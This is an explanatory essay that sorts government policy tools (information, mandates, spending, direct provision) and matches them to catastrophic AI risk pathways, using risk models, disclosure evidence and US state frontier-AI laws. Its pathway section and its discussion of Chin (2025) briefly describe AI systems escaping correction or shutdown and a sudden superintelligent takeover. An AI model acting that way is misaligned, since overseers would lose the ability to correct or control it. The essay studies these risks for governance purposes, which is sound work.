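# Which Government Policy Tools Fit Which Catastrophic AI Risks

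## What tools does a government have, and where do AI safety proposals fall among them?

A policy tool, also called a policy instrument, is a method that a government uses to deal with a public problem. Examples include driving licences, farm subsidies, public health warnings and fire brigades. Scholars of public administration have studied such tools as a subject in their own right since the early 1980s, mostly in housing, schools, welfare and pollution. People who worry about artificial intelligence now propose tools for a newer problem, the chance that AI contributes to a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity, or people losing control of AI systems.

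The many AI policy proposals usually called "regulation" differ widely. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. The paper sorts such laws by the harm at stake, the actor targeted (from chip manufacturers to end users), and design factors such as whether the law prevents harm or responds to it. Another way to sort them is by whether the government informs people, requires something of them, spends money, or does the job with its own staff. These methods fail for different reasons: warnings when nobody heeds them, rules when nobody enforces them, subsidies when they pay for work that would have happened anyway, and government services when the government cannot hire people able to run them.

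### What counts as a tool

Much of this literature uses the definition in Salamon (2001), *The New Governance and the Tools of Public Action*, which calls a tool an "identifiable method through which collective action is structured to address a public problem". "Identifiable" means that all examples of a tool have something in common, as grants do even though they differ in who may apply and for what. "Structured" means that the tool settles who takes part and in what role, and that the arrangement lasts. The action is "collective" because banks, hospitals, companies and local governments often do much of the work.

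A program applies a tool to a particular field, and a policy is a collection of programs with a common aim. For example, grant-making is a tool, a fund for research on controlling AI systems would be a program, and a national policy on AI safety might combine that fund with a licensing scheme and a testing centre.

The choice of tool matters because it affects who carries out the policy. Salamon gives the example of loan guarantees, in which a government promises to repay a bank if a borrower defaults. Bank lending officers then decide who gets the credit, and they have their own priorities, so the results differ from those of direct government lending. Similarly, a government that required outside audits of AI companies would leave some policy decisions to the auditors.

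Such indirect arrangements are the norm, at least in the United States. By Salamon's rough estimate, goods and services that federal employees provided directly made up about 5 percent of federal activity in fiscal year 1999. Adding income support, interest payments and direct loans brings the figure to 28 percent. The rest was contracts, grants, tax breaks, guarantees, insurance, regulation and similar tools.

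### Hood's four resources

In 1983 the British political scientist Christopher Hood published a classification of government tools based on the resources they draw on, and researchers still use it widely. His four resources are nodality (information), authority (legal power), treasure (exchangeable assets) and organisation (people and their infrastructure), as summarised in *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research* (Capano and Engeli, 2022).

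Nodality is a government's position at a point where information from many places meets. Because of this position, a government often knows things that others do not, and people tend to listen to it. An information tool uses that position to change behaviour by informing or persuading people. Authority is the legal power to demand, forbid or permit, and a mandate is any legally binding use of that power. Treasure is money and anything else a government can exchange. A spending tool works through public money, which the government either pays out or charges. Organisation is the government's own staff, buildings and equipment, and direct provision means that the government uses them to do the job itself.

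Hood then divided tools by their function. Detectors gather information about society, and effectors try to change it. Each of the four resources can serve either function, which gives eight types of tool. To detect danger from AI, a government can read what companies choose to publish, order them to hand over test results, pay for reports of dangerous flaws, or have its own staff test a model. It can act by issuing a warning, banning a release, funding defences or sending in a response team.

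A government may need a detector before it can sensibly choose an effector for AI, because private companies now hold critical information about the most advanced systems. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this situation with that of earlier technologies, which the US government funded and helped to develop.

### How to judge and compare tools

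Salamon proposes five criteria for judging a tool. Effectiveness is whether the tool achieves its purpose, whatever the cost. Efficiency compares the results with the costs. He wants costs to the government counted separately from costs to everyone else, because companies pay most of the cost of regulation, which makes it look cheap in a public budget. Equity can mean spreading benefits and burdens evenly or deliberately favouring people who have less. Manageability is how easily officials can run the tool, and it tends to fall as more separate actors are involved. The last criterion, legitimacy and political feasibility, covers whether a measure can win enough support to pass and whether the public accepts it as a proper use of power.

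Effectiveness is hard to measure even for ordinary programs, since their purposes are often vague. It is harder to measure for programs meant to prevent a catastrophe, because nothing happens when they succeed.

To predict how a tool will score, Salamon compares tools along four dimensions. Scholars most often use coerciveness, the extent to which a tool restricts behaviour rather than just encouraging or discouraging it. He rates liability law, information campaigns and tax breaks as low in coerciveness, grants, contracts and pollution charges as medium, and regulation as high. Other things being equal, he expects a more coercive tool to be more effective, because it leaves private actors less room to deviate. But it is also less efficient and requires heavy monitoring, since an agency has to track thousands of decisions in hundreds of firms. Coercive tools also provoke opposition. When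 the political movement behind a rule fades, the agency may face a hostile industry without allies and settle on terms that suit the industry, which political scientists call capture.

A tool is direct to the extent that the body that authorises or finances an activity also carries it out. Government services and information campaigns are direct, while grants and liability law are indirect. Salamon expects direct tools to be more effective and easier to manage, but harder to get through a legislature, because indirect tools give affected interests a share of the business. In the 1930s, for example, American banks dropped their opposition to a federal role in mortgage lending once the government chose to guarantee loans instead of making them. Directness is separate from coerciveness. An information campaign is direct but not very coercive, while American environmental regulation is coercive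 but leaves much of the work to states and localities.

Automaticity measures how much a tool relies on existing systems, such as markets, courts or the tax system. Liability law and pollution charges score high. Relying on existing systems reduces administrative work, but those systems also serve other purposes, and they may be what failed in the first place. Salamon notes that demands for safety regulation grew out of disappointment with the courts. Visibility measures how clearly a tool appears in a government's budget review. Grants and corrective taxes appear there, but regulation hardly does, which may explain why pollution charges have made so little progress despite their appeal to economists. A tax on the computing power that AI companies use would be just as visible.

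Salamon concludes that politics pushes governments towards tools that are indirect, automatic and hard to see, which are also the tools officials find hardest to manage and keep focused on their purpose. He cautions that the links between a tool's dimensions and its results are "more in the nature of plausible hypotheses than proven facts".

Some evidence on AI fits Salamon's expectation about politics, though it cannot test his expectation about effectiveness. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to rate 11 categories of measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were not optimistic about most of them. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions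 on particular actors lowest. This roughly reverses the order of Salamon's coerciveness scale, with the least coercive measures rated highest. But the ratings covered feasibility as well as desirability, so the low rating for mandatory audits may partly reflect a belief in early 2025 that Congress would not pass them, and such beliefs go out of date quickly.

### Rival classifications

Other scholars classify tools differently from Hood. The Swedish scholar Evert Vedung sorts them by how much force they involve, into sticks (regulation), carrots (economic means) and sermons (information). Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram sort them by the underlying assumptions about why people act, into authority, incentive, capacity, symbolic or hortatory, and learning tools. *Networks and the Tools of Government* (2013), an analytic note from Harvard, reproduces Michael O'Hare's list of eight verbs: make,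 buy, tax, subsidize, oblige, prohibit, implore and inform. These fit neatly into Hood's resources, since "make" is direct provision, the next three are spending, "oblige" and "prohibit" are mandates, and the last two are information.

No single classification of policy tools has become standard, because a tool has several features and any of them can serve as the basis for sorting. Capano and Engeli give the example of a legal sanction, which Vedung classes as regulation because it coerces, and Schneider and Ingram class as an incentive because people comply to avoid it. Categories also overlap, since a tax both needs legal authority and moves money. Even the number of tools is disputed, and Salamon found counts from sixteen to sixty-three in general catalogues. He concludes that several classifications can be right at once, each bringing out something different. Capano and Engeli are more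 critical of this variety, describing the field as a Tower of Babel, and they advise researchers to choose a scheme that suits their question.

For catastrophic AI risk, Hood's scheme has a practical advantage over Vedung's because it has a category for work that the government does itself. Serious proposals of this kind include government testing centres and state-run AI laboratories. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) and *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) also draw on Hood's four resources to analyse AI policy.

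The scheme also leaves little room for measures that companies or professions design without the state, as Capano and Engeli point out. AI has many such measures, which may reduce danger but are not tools of government. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* examines how business and civil society can manage technical risks, shape incentives for safety and support public trust.

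### Sorting the AI proposals

Lists of tools written specifically for AI map onto the four kinds unevenly. GovAI's *AI Policy Levers*, by a research centre on AI governance, ranks ten levers by how likely the US government is to use them on AI for explicit national security purposes. From most to least likely, they are:

- federal research and development spending
- restrictions on foreign investment
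- export controls
- visa vetting
- extended visa pathways
- secrecy orders
- screening of research before publication
- the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry
- antitrust enforcement
- the "born secret" doctrine, under which certain nuclear information is classified from the moment it exists

The top item of the ten is spending. Nearly all the others rely on legal authority, and none clearly works by informing people.

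The Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, uses a broader classification in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025). The brief names five types of intervention and traces each through AI infrastructure, development and deployment. Two are "hard" governance, meaning binding law, and "soft" governance, meaning non-binding standards and principles. Another two, investment and procurement, work through money. The fifth covers informal pressure on companies and general policies that happen to affect AI, such as energy policy. The brief lists publicly funded supercomputers under investment, so it has no separate category for work by the government's own staff and facilities.

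Most measures can be classified by what the government expects to change the target's behaviour. The target is the person or body that has to act differently for the danger to fall. A measure is an information tool if the government relies on somebody knowing or believing something new, a mandate if it relies on the force of law, and a spending tool if it relies on money. If government staff do the protective work themselves, the measure is direct provision. Nearly all measures, including grant programs, have a statute behind them, so the presence of a statute does not help to classify them.

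One objection to sorting this way comes from Michael Howlett and M. Ramesh, whom Capano and Engeli cite. They warned against classifying tools by their intent instead of by the resource they use, because intentions are hard to read and two officials may back the same measure for different reasons. The warning is fair, so some placements below are debatable. But a tool fails when what it depends on doesn't happen, so anyone matching tools to dangers needs to know what each tool depends on.

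Nineteen proposals sort as follows.

| Kind | Proposal | Who has to act differently | What the government counts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Government warnings about AI hazards | Companies, hospitals, utilities, the public | New knowledge of a danger |
| Information | Published safety frameworks (a developer's written plan for handling severe risks) | AI developers | Scrutiny by customers, investors, journalists and officials |
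| Information | Serious-incident reporting | AI developers | Officials and other companies learning from failures |
| Information | Whistleblower protection | AI developers | The prospect that employees will report dangers |
| Information | Voluntary accords | AI developers | Persuasion and reputation |
| Mandate | Licensing | AI developers | The need for permission to train or release a model |
| Mandate | Release bans | AI developers | A legal prohibition |
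| Mandate | Export controls on AI chips | Chip companies and resellers | A prohibition on unapproved sales abroad |
| Mandate | Customer checks for rented computing power | Cloud companies | A duty to identify customers and refuse some |
| Mandate | DNA-synthesis screening | Firms that make DNA to order | A duty to check orders for dangerous sequences |
| Mandate | Safeguards inside AI chips | Chip designers | A duty to build in features such as usage logs |
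| Mandate | Liability for AI harms | AI developers and users | A court's power to order payment |
| Spending | Research grants | Scientists and engineers | Pay for safety work |
| Spending | Advance purchase of defences | Makers of vaccines, protective equipment or security software | A guaranteed buyer |
| Spending | Compute taxes | Heavy users of computing power | A higher price |
| Spending | Safety conditions in procurement | Companies that sell to government | The value of the contract |
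| Direct provision | Government testing of AI models | Government's own testers | Their skill and their access to models |
| Direct provision | Emergency response to AI incidents | Government's own responders | Their readiness |
| Direct provision | A state-run AI laboratory | Government's own researchers | Their ability to do the work |

Some of these labels cover more than one design. *The AI regulator's toolbox* (2024), an inventory of governance practices, distinguishes licences for whole organisations, as in banking, from approval of individual training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Approving a training run resembles approving a clinical trial. *Radical Optionality* lists both voluntary and mandatory testing before release. The government's testers do the same work in either case, but mandatory testing adds a legal mandate for developers to submit their models.

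Where audits by outside experts belong in the table depends on what the law requires. If a company must pass one to keep its licence, the audit is part of a mandate. If the auditor publishes the results and the law requires nothing further, the audit is an information tool.

Five entries in the table need a defence. The first is mandated disclosure, which the table puts under information even though the law compels a company to publish its safety framework or report an incident. In Hood's terms, a reporting duty does use authority to detect. But filing a report does not itself make a model safer, and the government relies on what readers do with it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says the European duty is meant to inform risk assessment and narrow the gap in knowledge between AI companies and government. *Networks and the Tools of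 Government* also puts mandated disclosure under information, but cautions that its effect depends on whether outsiders use what they learn to demand better conduct. *Deciding how to respond*, however, classes mandatory impact assessments as a hybrid. If a law also requires a company to follow the framework it has published, that further duty is a mandate.

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, resembles a spending tool but is a mandate, because a court orders the company to pay the victim with private money. It is an unusual mandate. Salamon ranks it low on coerciveness, and a company facing liability decides for itself which precautions are worth taking. Salamon also ranks it low on directness, because victims and courts do the work that inspectors would do under a regulation.

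With procurement conditions, a government buys AI systems only from companies that meet certain safety terms. These conditions are a spending tool because they target the seller, which can ignore them if it does not want the contract. Their strength therefore depends on how much the company wants the government's business. *Deciding how to respond* calls procurement rules a hybrid too, which has some merit, since the rules do bind the officials who sign contracts.

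Voluntary accords are public promises that companies make at a government's urging, for instance to test models before release. If a company can withdraw and suffer only embarrassment, the government is relying on persuasion, so the accord is an information tool. Often, though, governments apply more pressure. The Global Network Initiative reports that Chinese officials have informally pressed companies to buy locally made AI chips. If a company complies because it expects refusal to lead to a law or a lost contract, the accord belongs with mandates or spending tools, respectively. A measure's name doesn't determine which kind of tool it is. Salamon recalls, for example, that Franklin Roosevelt insisted on a symbolic employee contribution to Social Security so that he could present the program as insurance.

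### Four pathways to catastrophe

Matching policy tools to dangers also requires understanding the dangers. A pathway, which AI safety researchers also call a threat model, is a causal chain from something an AI system can do to a catastrophe. Many of these chains begin with a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Some developers keep their models on servers they control, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

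In misuse, a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. In loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend, and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. In racing, companies or states skip precautions they would otherwise take because they fear falling behind competitors in building more powerful AI. In a seizure of power, a small group inside a government or company uses AI to take or keep control of a society without lawful authority.

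## What decides whether a tool fits a risk?

A policy tool has to suit the reason the people it targets are not already acting well. *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools* (Schneider and Ingram, 1990) lists five possible reasons. People may think the law does not tell or allow them to act. They may lack the incentive to act, or the ability. They may disagree with the goal or the method. Or the problem may be so poorly understood that nobody knows what to do about it.

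Each of their five families of tools addresses one of these reasons. Authority tools are bare commands and permissions, which work on people who obey out of duty, like a motorist who stops at a red light at night with no other car in sight. Schneider and Ingram observe that governments use them mainly on their own officials, and nearly always add another motive when they address the public. Incentive tools, from subsidies to prison, work if the target weighs gains against losses, has a real choice and knows enough to make it. Capacity tools supply information, training or money to people who already want to act. Hortatory tools appeal to values, as when Texas adopted the anti-litter slogan "Don't Mess With Texas" after an analysis traced much of the litter to men under 35. Learning tools, such as trials, evaluations and wide local discretion, suit problems that nobody yet understands.

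A policy tool does little good if it doesn't address why someone fails to reduce a risk. If a hospital cannot afford the security staff to protect its network from hackers who use AI, a fine would take away money it needs to hire them. Free training would not change the behaviour of an AI developer that knows how to secure its models but skips the work because its competitors do. A terrorist rejects the goal of preventing harm, so the government has to use force or get somebody else to withhold the means of attack. Loss of control may be the hardest case. If nobody knows a reliable way to control a very capable AI system, a penalty can make a developer stop or search for a method, but it cannot make the developer apply one.

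These families do not match the four kinds of tool one to one. A warning builds capacity when it gives a hospital facts it lacked, and exhorts when it appeals to a company's conscience. Direct provision does not really fit the scheme, because no private target has to change its behavior, but the government's own staff need the ability and the motive to do the work well.

Schneider and Ingram offered a framework for research, and wrote that earlier studies had revealed little about how the effects of different tools compare. Governments also do not reliably choose tools this way. Schneider and Ingram suggest that whether a government rewards or punishes a group may depend more on the group's political power and status than on its behaviour. Linder and Peters (1989), in *Instruments of Government*, likewise argue that officials' ideas about the proper tool for a job influence how they respond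 to circumstances when choosing one. A tool's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it fits.

### Tracing the pathway step by step

A government has to work out whose behaviour matters before it asks why a target is not acting well. Safety engineers do this by modelling the pathways that lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine them. For AI, the work starts with a scenario. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a well-formed scenario includes the initial hazard, the conditions it needs, the events that follow in causal order, the places where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm.

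Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws such chains for six risks. In the biological one, a developer releases an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. A government can act early in the chain by limiting what the tool can do, or late by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. Chin places measures against a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI mainly at the start of the chain, where developers would halt before reaching dangerous capabilities. He places most measures against a gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human labour until people lose their autonomy, late in the chain, because people want the capable AI that starts it. Each chain is a single scenario without probabilities, and the sudden takeover chain comes from a work of fiction.

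*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt gets through every step, times the harm. In an invented example, ten groups each attempt two attacks a year, and the three steps of an attack succeed 50, 20 and 10 percent of the time. Then 1 percent of the 20 yearly attempts succeed, or one every five years on average. If each successful attack does $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $200 million a year. Halving the number of groups, the success rate of any one step, or the damage per attack would reduce that to $100 million.

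Because the terms multiply, halving the success rate of an easy step reduces the risk as much as halving that of a hard one. A government can therefore look for a chokepoint, a step that passes through a few actors whom it can reach. A bottleneck, by contrast, is a step that limits what the attacker can do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses bottleneck analysis, in which assessors consider whether each of an AI system's capabilities or areas of knowledge could be the critical constraint on harm. A step that is both is an especially good place to intervene. But halving a step's success rate halves the risk only if attackers cannot bypass that step.

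### Seven questions to ask of a pathway

Once the steps are laid out, seven questions help to show which tools could work:

1. Who is the target, and can the law reach them?
2. Does the government know what to require?
3. Can officials observe compliance?
4. Can anyone reverse the harm, or pay for it?
5. How many actors must comply?
6. How fast does the harm arrive?
7. Is the government itself a source of the risk?

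Curl and Rozenshtein point out that ordinary law enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction. Foreign states, anonymous attackers and AI systems themselves do not qualify, so a government may have to target somebody else on the pathway. Chip suppliers are the usual example. By Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, NVIDIA has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Acting this early on the pathway is imprecise, because a limit on chips holds back medical research as much as weapons work.

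The actor who is easiest to reach may be the wrong one to hold responsible. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend starting from the tort law principle that responsibility belongs with whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For deliberate misuse, they note, that may be the user. The user is often the hardest person for the law to find.

A government that can reach the target still has to know what to require. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Jackson and colleagues report that experts disagree about which methods qualify. Such a rule leaves much of that choice to the companies.

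Research may eventually settle what to require, but perhaps too late. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for US policymakers, suggests asking advocates of a policy what evidence would change their minds and whether they expect it while there is still time to act. It also treats government capacity as the foundation for everything else, since officials who cannot evaluate AI systems depend on outsiders to learn what those systems do.

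Some duties are much easier to check than others. Officials can easily see whether a developer submitted a model for review or whether a shipment of chips crossed a border. To find out whether a company's internal practices match its public promises, they need audits, investigations or whistleblowers. Larger fines may not make up for poor detection. A $100 million fine with a 1 percent chance of detection has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $1 million, but Curl and Rozenshtein argue that it deters less in practice because the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity.

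If somebody can undo the harm or compensate the victims, a government can reasonably wait to respond until after the harm occurs, and learn from what went wrong. Rules that act in advance require it to predict the harm, and they may forbid too much. For catastrophes, prevention is the better choice, because payment cannot bring back the dead and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed any company's assets. The limit on what companies can pay is central to the economist Steven Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation.

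The number of actors matters partly because a small industry is easier to monitor. It matters more when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each developer independently has a 95 percent chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is 77 percent with five developers and 8 percent with fifty. A tool that depends on universal compliance may therefore suit an industry of five companies but be useless once fifty can build the same thing. Partial compliance still helps when harms add up, as with many small frauds.

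Policy tools that begin with a report are less useful against fast harms. An attack on a power grid may be over before officials read the first report, whereas the slow displacement of human decision-makers leaves time to notice and correct mistakes. Fast harms call for barriers already in place, or for responders who can act without waiting for new legal powers.

Finally, many tools depend on the government trying to reduce the danger. In a race between states, governments are themselves competing, and a domestic agency cannot easily restrain the leaders who appoint its head. Officials may also be the ones who seize power. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands often requires centralised power. Centralised power is reassuring only if the body that holds it is itself under control.

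### Where governance breaks down

Curl and Rozenshtein list seven design factors that largely overlap with the seven questions, including enforcement, reversibility, speed and concentration of power. They do not turn the factors into a procedure, because the factors conflict. Encouraging open-weight models, for instance, may spread power more widely while making it harder to restrict malicious users. They generally prefer strengthening defences to restricting attackers where possible. The seven questions help explain the appeal of this approach. A defensive tool is aimed at a hospital or utility that wants the help, rather than at an attacker who may be abroad and unwilling to cooperate.

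A different approach starts from failure. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, built a set of test cases for AI programs that predict the effects of policies. An earlier version of their system classified 57 cases, from nuclear smuggling to AI releases, by which link in governance failed. Their seven recurring patterns are:

| What goes wrong | Link that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive actor is outside the jurisdiction | Coverage | Ships that sail under flags of convenience |
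| Officials see the problem but lack the power to act | Enforcement | AI reporting duties without power to order a pause |
| A capability escapes its holder | Containment | EternalBlue, a leaked hacking tool that the 2017 WannaCry attack reused |
| A public release spreads beyond recall | Containment | Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights |
| The danger grows faster than institutions respond | Timeliness | The World Health Organization's late emergency declaration on Ebola |
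| Rivals cannot check each other's restraint | Verification | The Anglo-German naval race |
| Many users depend on one component with no fallback | Resilience | The 2010 "flash crash" in US stock markets |

Identifying the failed link helps in choosing a remedy, because two policies against the same harm can fail for different reasons. A rule that domestic cloud companies must report large AI training runs fails on coverage, because a developer can rent computers abroad. Higher fines would raise costs only for the companies already covered, while customer checks that also apply to rentals abroad would address the gap. If companies must report serious incidents to an agency that cannot order a pause, the weak link is enforcement, and a more detailed reporting form would not help.

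A policy's weak link also depends on its design. If developers must test models for dangerous capabilities only once, before release, the test misses capabilities that emerge later. If developers run the tests themselves without an audit, they can choose favourable ones. If the requirement applies only to domestic developers, foreign developers can still release untested models.

Le and colleagues score a policy by multiplying six factors: relevance, coverage, verification, enforcement, timeliness and containment. If any factor is close to zero, so is the whole score. That is a useful discipline, but the scheme's diagnoses of past failures are shaky. A language model given only neutral facts about eleven failures picked the same point of failure as the official inquiry in eight. The researchers' own labels matched the inquiry's findings in four of the eight cases they had coded. For the Fukushima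 nuclear accident and the 2003 North American blackout, the inquiries stressed weak enforcement, while the researchers had recorded a lack of resilience. The scheme works better as a checklist of possible weaknesses than as a way to determine what went wrong.

### A simple model of coverage

Two factors, coverage and effectiveness, are enough to show how a strong tool can do less good than a weak one. Let R be the expected harm from a pathway if the government does nothing. Coverage, c, is the share of R that passes through the actors the tool reaches. Effectiveness, e, is the share of the covered risk that the tool removes. The uncovered risk stays at R(1 − c) and the covered risk falls to Rc(1 − e), so the total remaining risk is R(1 − ce).

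A tool that is 90 percent effective with 40 percent coverage removes 36 percent of the risk, while one that is 50 percent effective with 95 percent coverage removes 47.5 percent. Making the first tool perfectly effective would remove another 4 percentage points, but extending its coverage from 40 to 50 percent would remove another 9. In general, adding a point to the lower of the two figures removes more risk than adding a point to the higher one, so if improvements cost the same, it is better to work on the lower figure.

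These figures assume that a blocked actor gives up. Displacement happens when the actor moves to a route that the tool does not reach. If d is the share of the blocked risk that reappears elsewhere, the remaining risk is R(1 − ce(1 − d)). The two tools then remove the following shares of the total:

| Share of blocked risk that moves elsewhere | 90% effective, 40% coverage | 50% effective, 95% coverage |
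|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 47.5% |
| Half | 18% | 23.75% |
| Same as the uncovered share (60% and 5%) | 14.4% | 45.1% |

The last row is based on a guess that displacement rises in proportion to the share of risk left uncovered. The exact relationship is unknown, but blocked actors can presumably switch routes more easily when more routes are open. If so, a tool with low coverage addresses less of the risk and also loses more of its effect to displacement.

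Displacement can even make a tool harmful. If a rule drives malicious users from monitored services to unmonitored open-weight models, and they do more damage there than they otherwise would have, d is greater than 1. If d is 1.2, the first tool would raise the total risk by about 7 percent. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a milder version, in which rules that bind only established companies shift business to less scrupulous ones.

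### What the model leaves out

Coverage is the share of risk a tool reaches, which can differ greatly from the share of companies it reaches. A safety standard could bind 95 percent of developers and miss the few that cause most of the danger. Coverage and effectiveness also affect each other, since a stricter rule may be more effective against the developers who stay but give more developers a reason to leave. Coverage also changes over time. Curl and Rozenshtein note that restrictions on chips encourage rival suppliers and more efficient algorithms, both of which weaken the chokepoint.

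The model also adds risks together. This is a fair approximation when each risk is small, but not when catastrophe is likely. If two independent routes each have a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the combined chance is 75 percent. Closing one route lowers it to 50 percent, a cut of a third, whereas adding the risks would predict a cut of a half. Real routes may also be connected, and Jackson and colleagues criticise simple risk models for leaving such connections out. For example, a group skilled enough to evade one safeguard may well be able to evade the next.

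Most of the numbers for AI are expert guesses. US aviation regulators can require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Jackson and colleagues write that engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace can specify how a system may fail, but that general-purpose AI operates in settings too open for that. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI are scarce, and do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. Even with good estimates of c and e, a government that does not know which pathway has the largest R cannot use those estimates alone to decide where to spend effort.

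The formula also leaves out the tool's costs and any new danger it creates. Moving all advanced AI development into one state laboratory might give a government nearly complete coverage of accidents and misuse at private companies, but it would also give whoever controls the laboratory a means of seizing power. The calculation then needs a term for the risk the tool itself creates, which may grow as coverage does.

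## When do information and persuasion reduce danger?

Most American law on catastrophic AI risk so far uses information tools. California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the federal government relies on public promises.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) describes disclosure as a cycle. A company produces data about a danger. Somebody able to act, such as a customer, an investor or an official, receives the data, understands it and changes a decision. The company then notices the reaction and changes its conduct. If each step had an independent 50 percent chance of working, disclosure would change conduct one time in eight. The cycle can also be shorter, because managers who have to measure a problem for the first time may fix it before any outsider reacts.

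### Toxic releases and restaurant grades

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories had to report every year how much of each listed chemical they released, but the law set no limit on the amounts. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that publicly traded companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Over the first decade or so, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half.

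Some of that decline may not have happened. Factories estimated their own releases, and *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) found that government air monitors did not always record matching declines. The reports on lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful. Factories also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a threshold amount, even if they still release some of it. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) calculated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts. Researchers also have no good comparison group, because the inventory covered the whole country at once, shortly before Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

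The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades reduce illness is weaker than it once seemed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. For years this was a standard example of disclosure that works. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading had the same drop in illness.

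Diners are about as well placed as anyone to use a disclosure, because they bear the harm themselves, can easily read a letter grade, and usually have another restaurant nearby. A company that buys access to an AI model has much less reason to act on a safety report, because it gets the full benefit of using the model but would bear only a tiny share of the harm from, say, an engineered pandemic. Customer pressure is therefore likely to be weaker for catastrophic AI risks than for food poisoning.

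### What the state laws make developers publish

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they differ mainly in the following ways.

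| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
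| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three make large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer decides what the framework contains. The California act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the risks from a developer's internal use of its models and the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but it does not set those thresholds. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

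This design gives companies a reason to be vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. Published frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The fines are also small. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger ones.

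Still, publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. Before January, such a lapse would have risked only the company's reputation, but under SB 53 it can lead to a fine. Only the state attorney general can sue, so the group's complaint can lead to a fine only if that office takes it up.

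### Reporting near misses

Incident reports are meant for people who can prevent the next accident. The best-known reporting system is in aviation. It grew out of the crash of a TWA flight near Washington in December 1974, which killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake, but United had warned only its own pilots.

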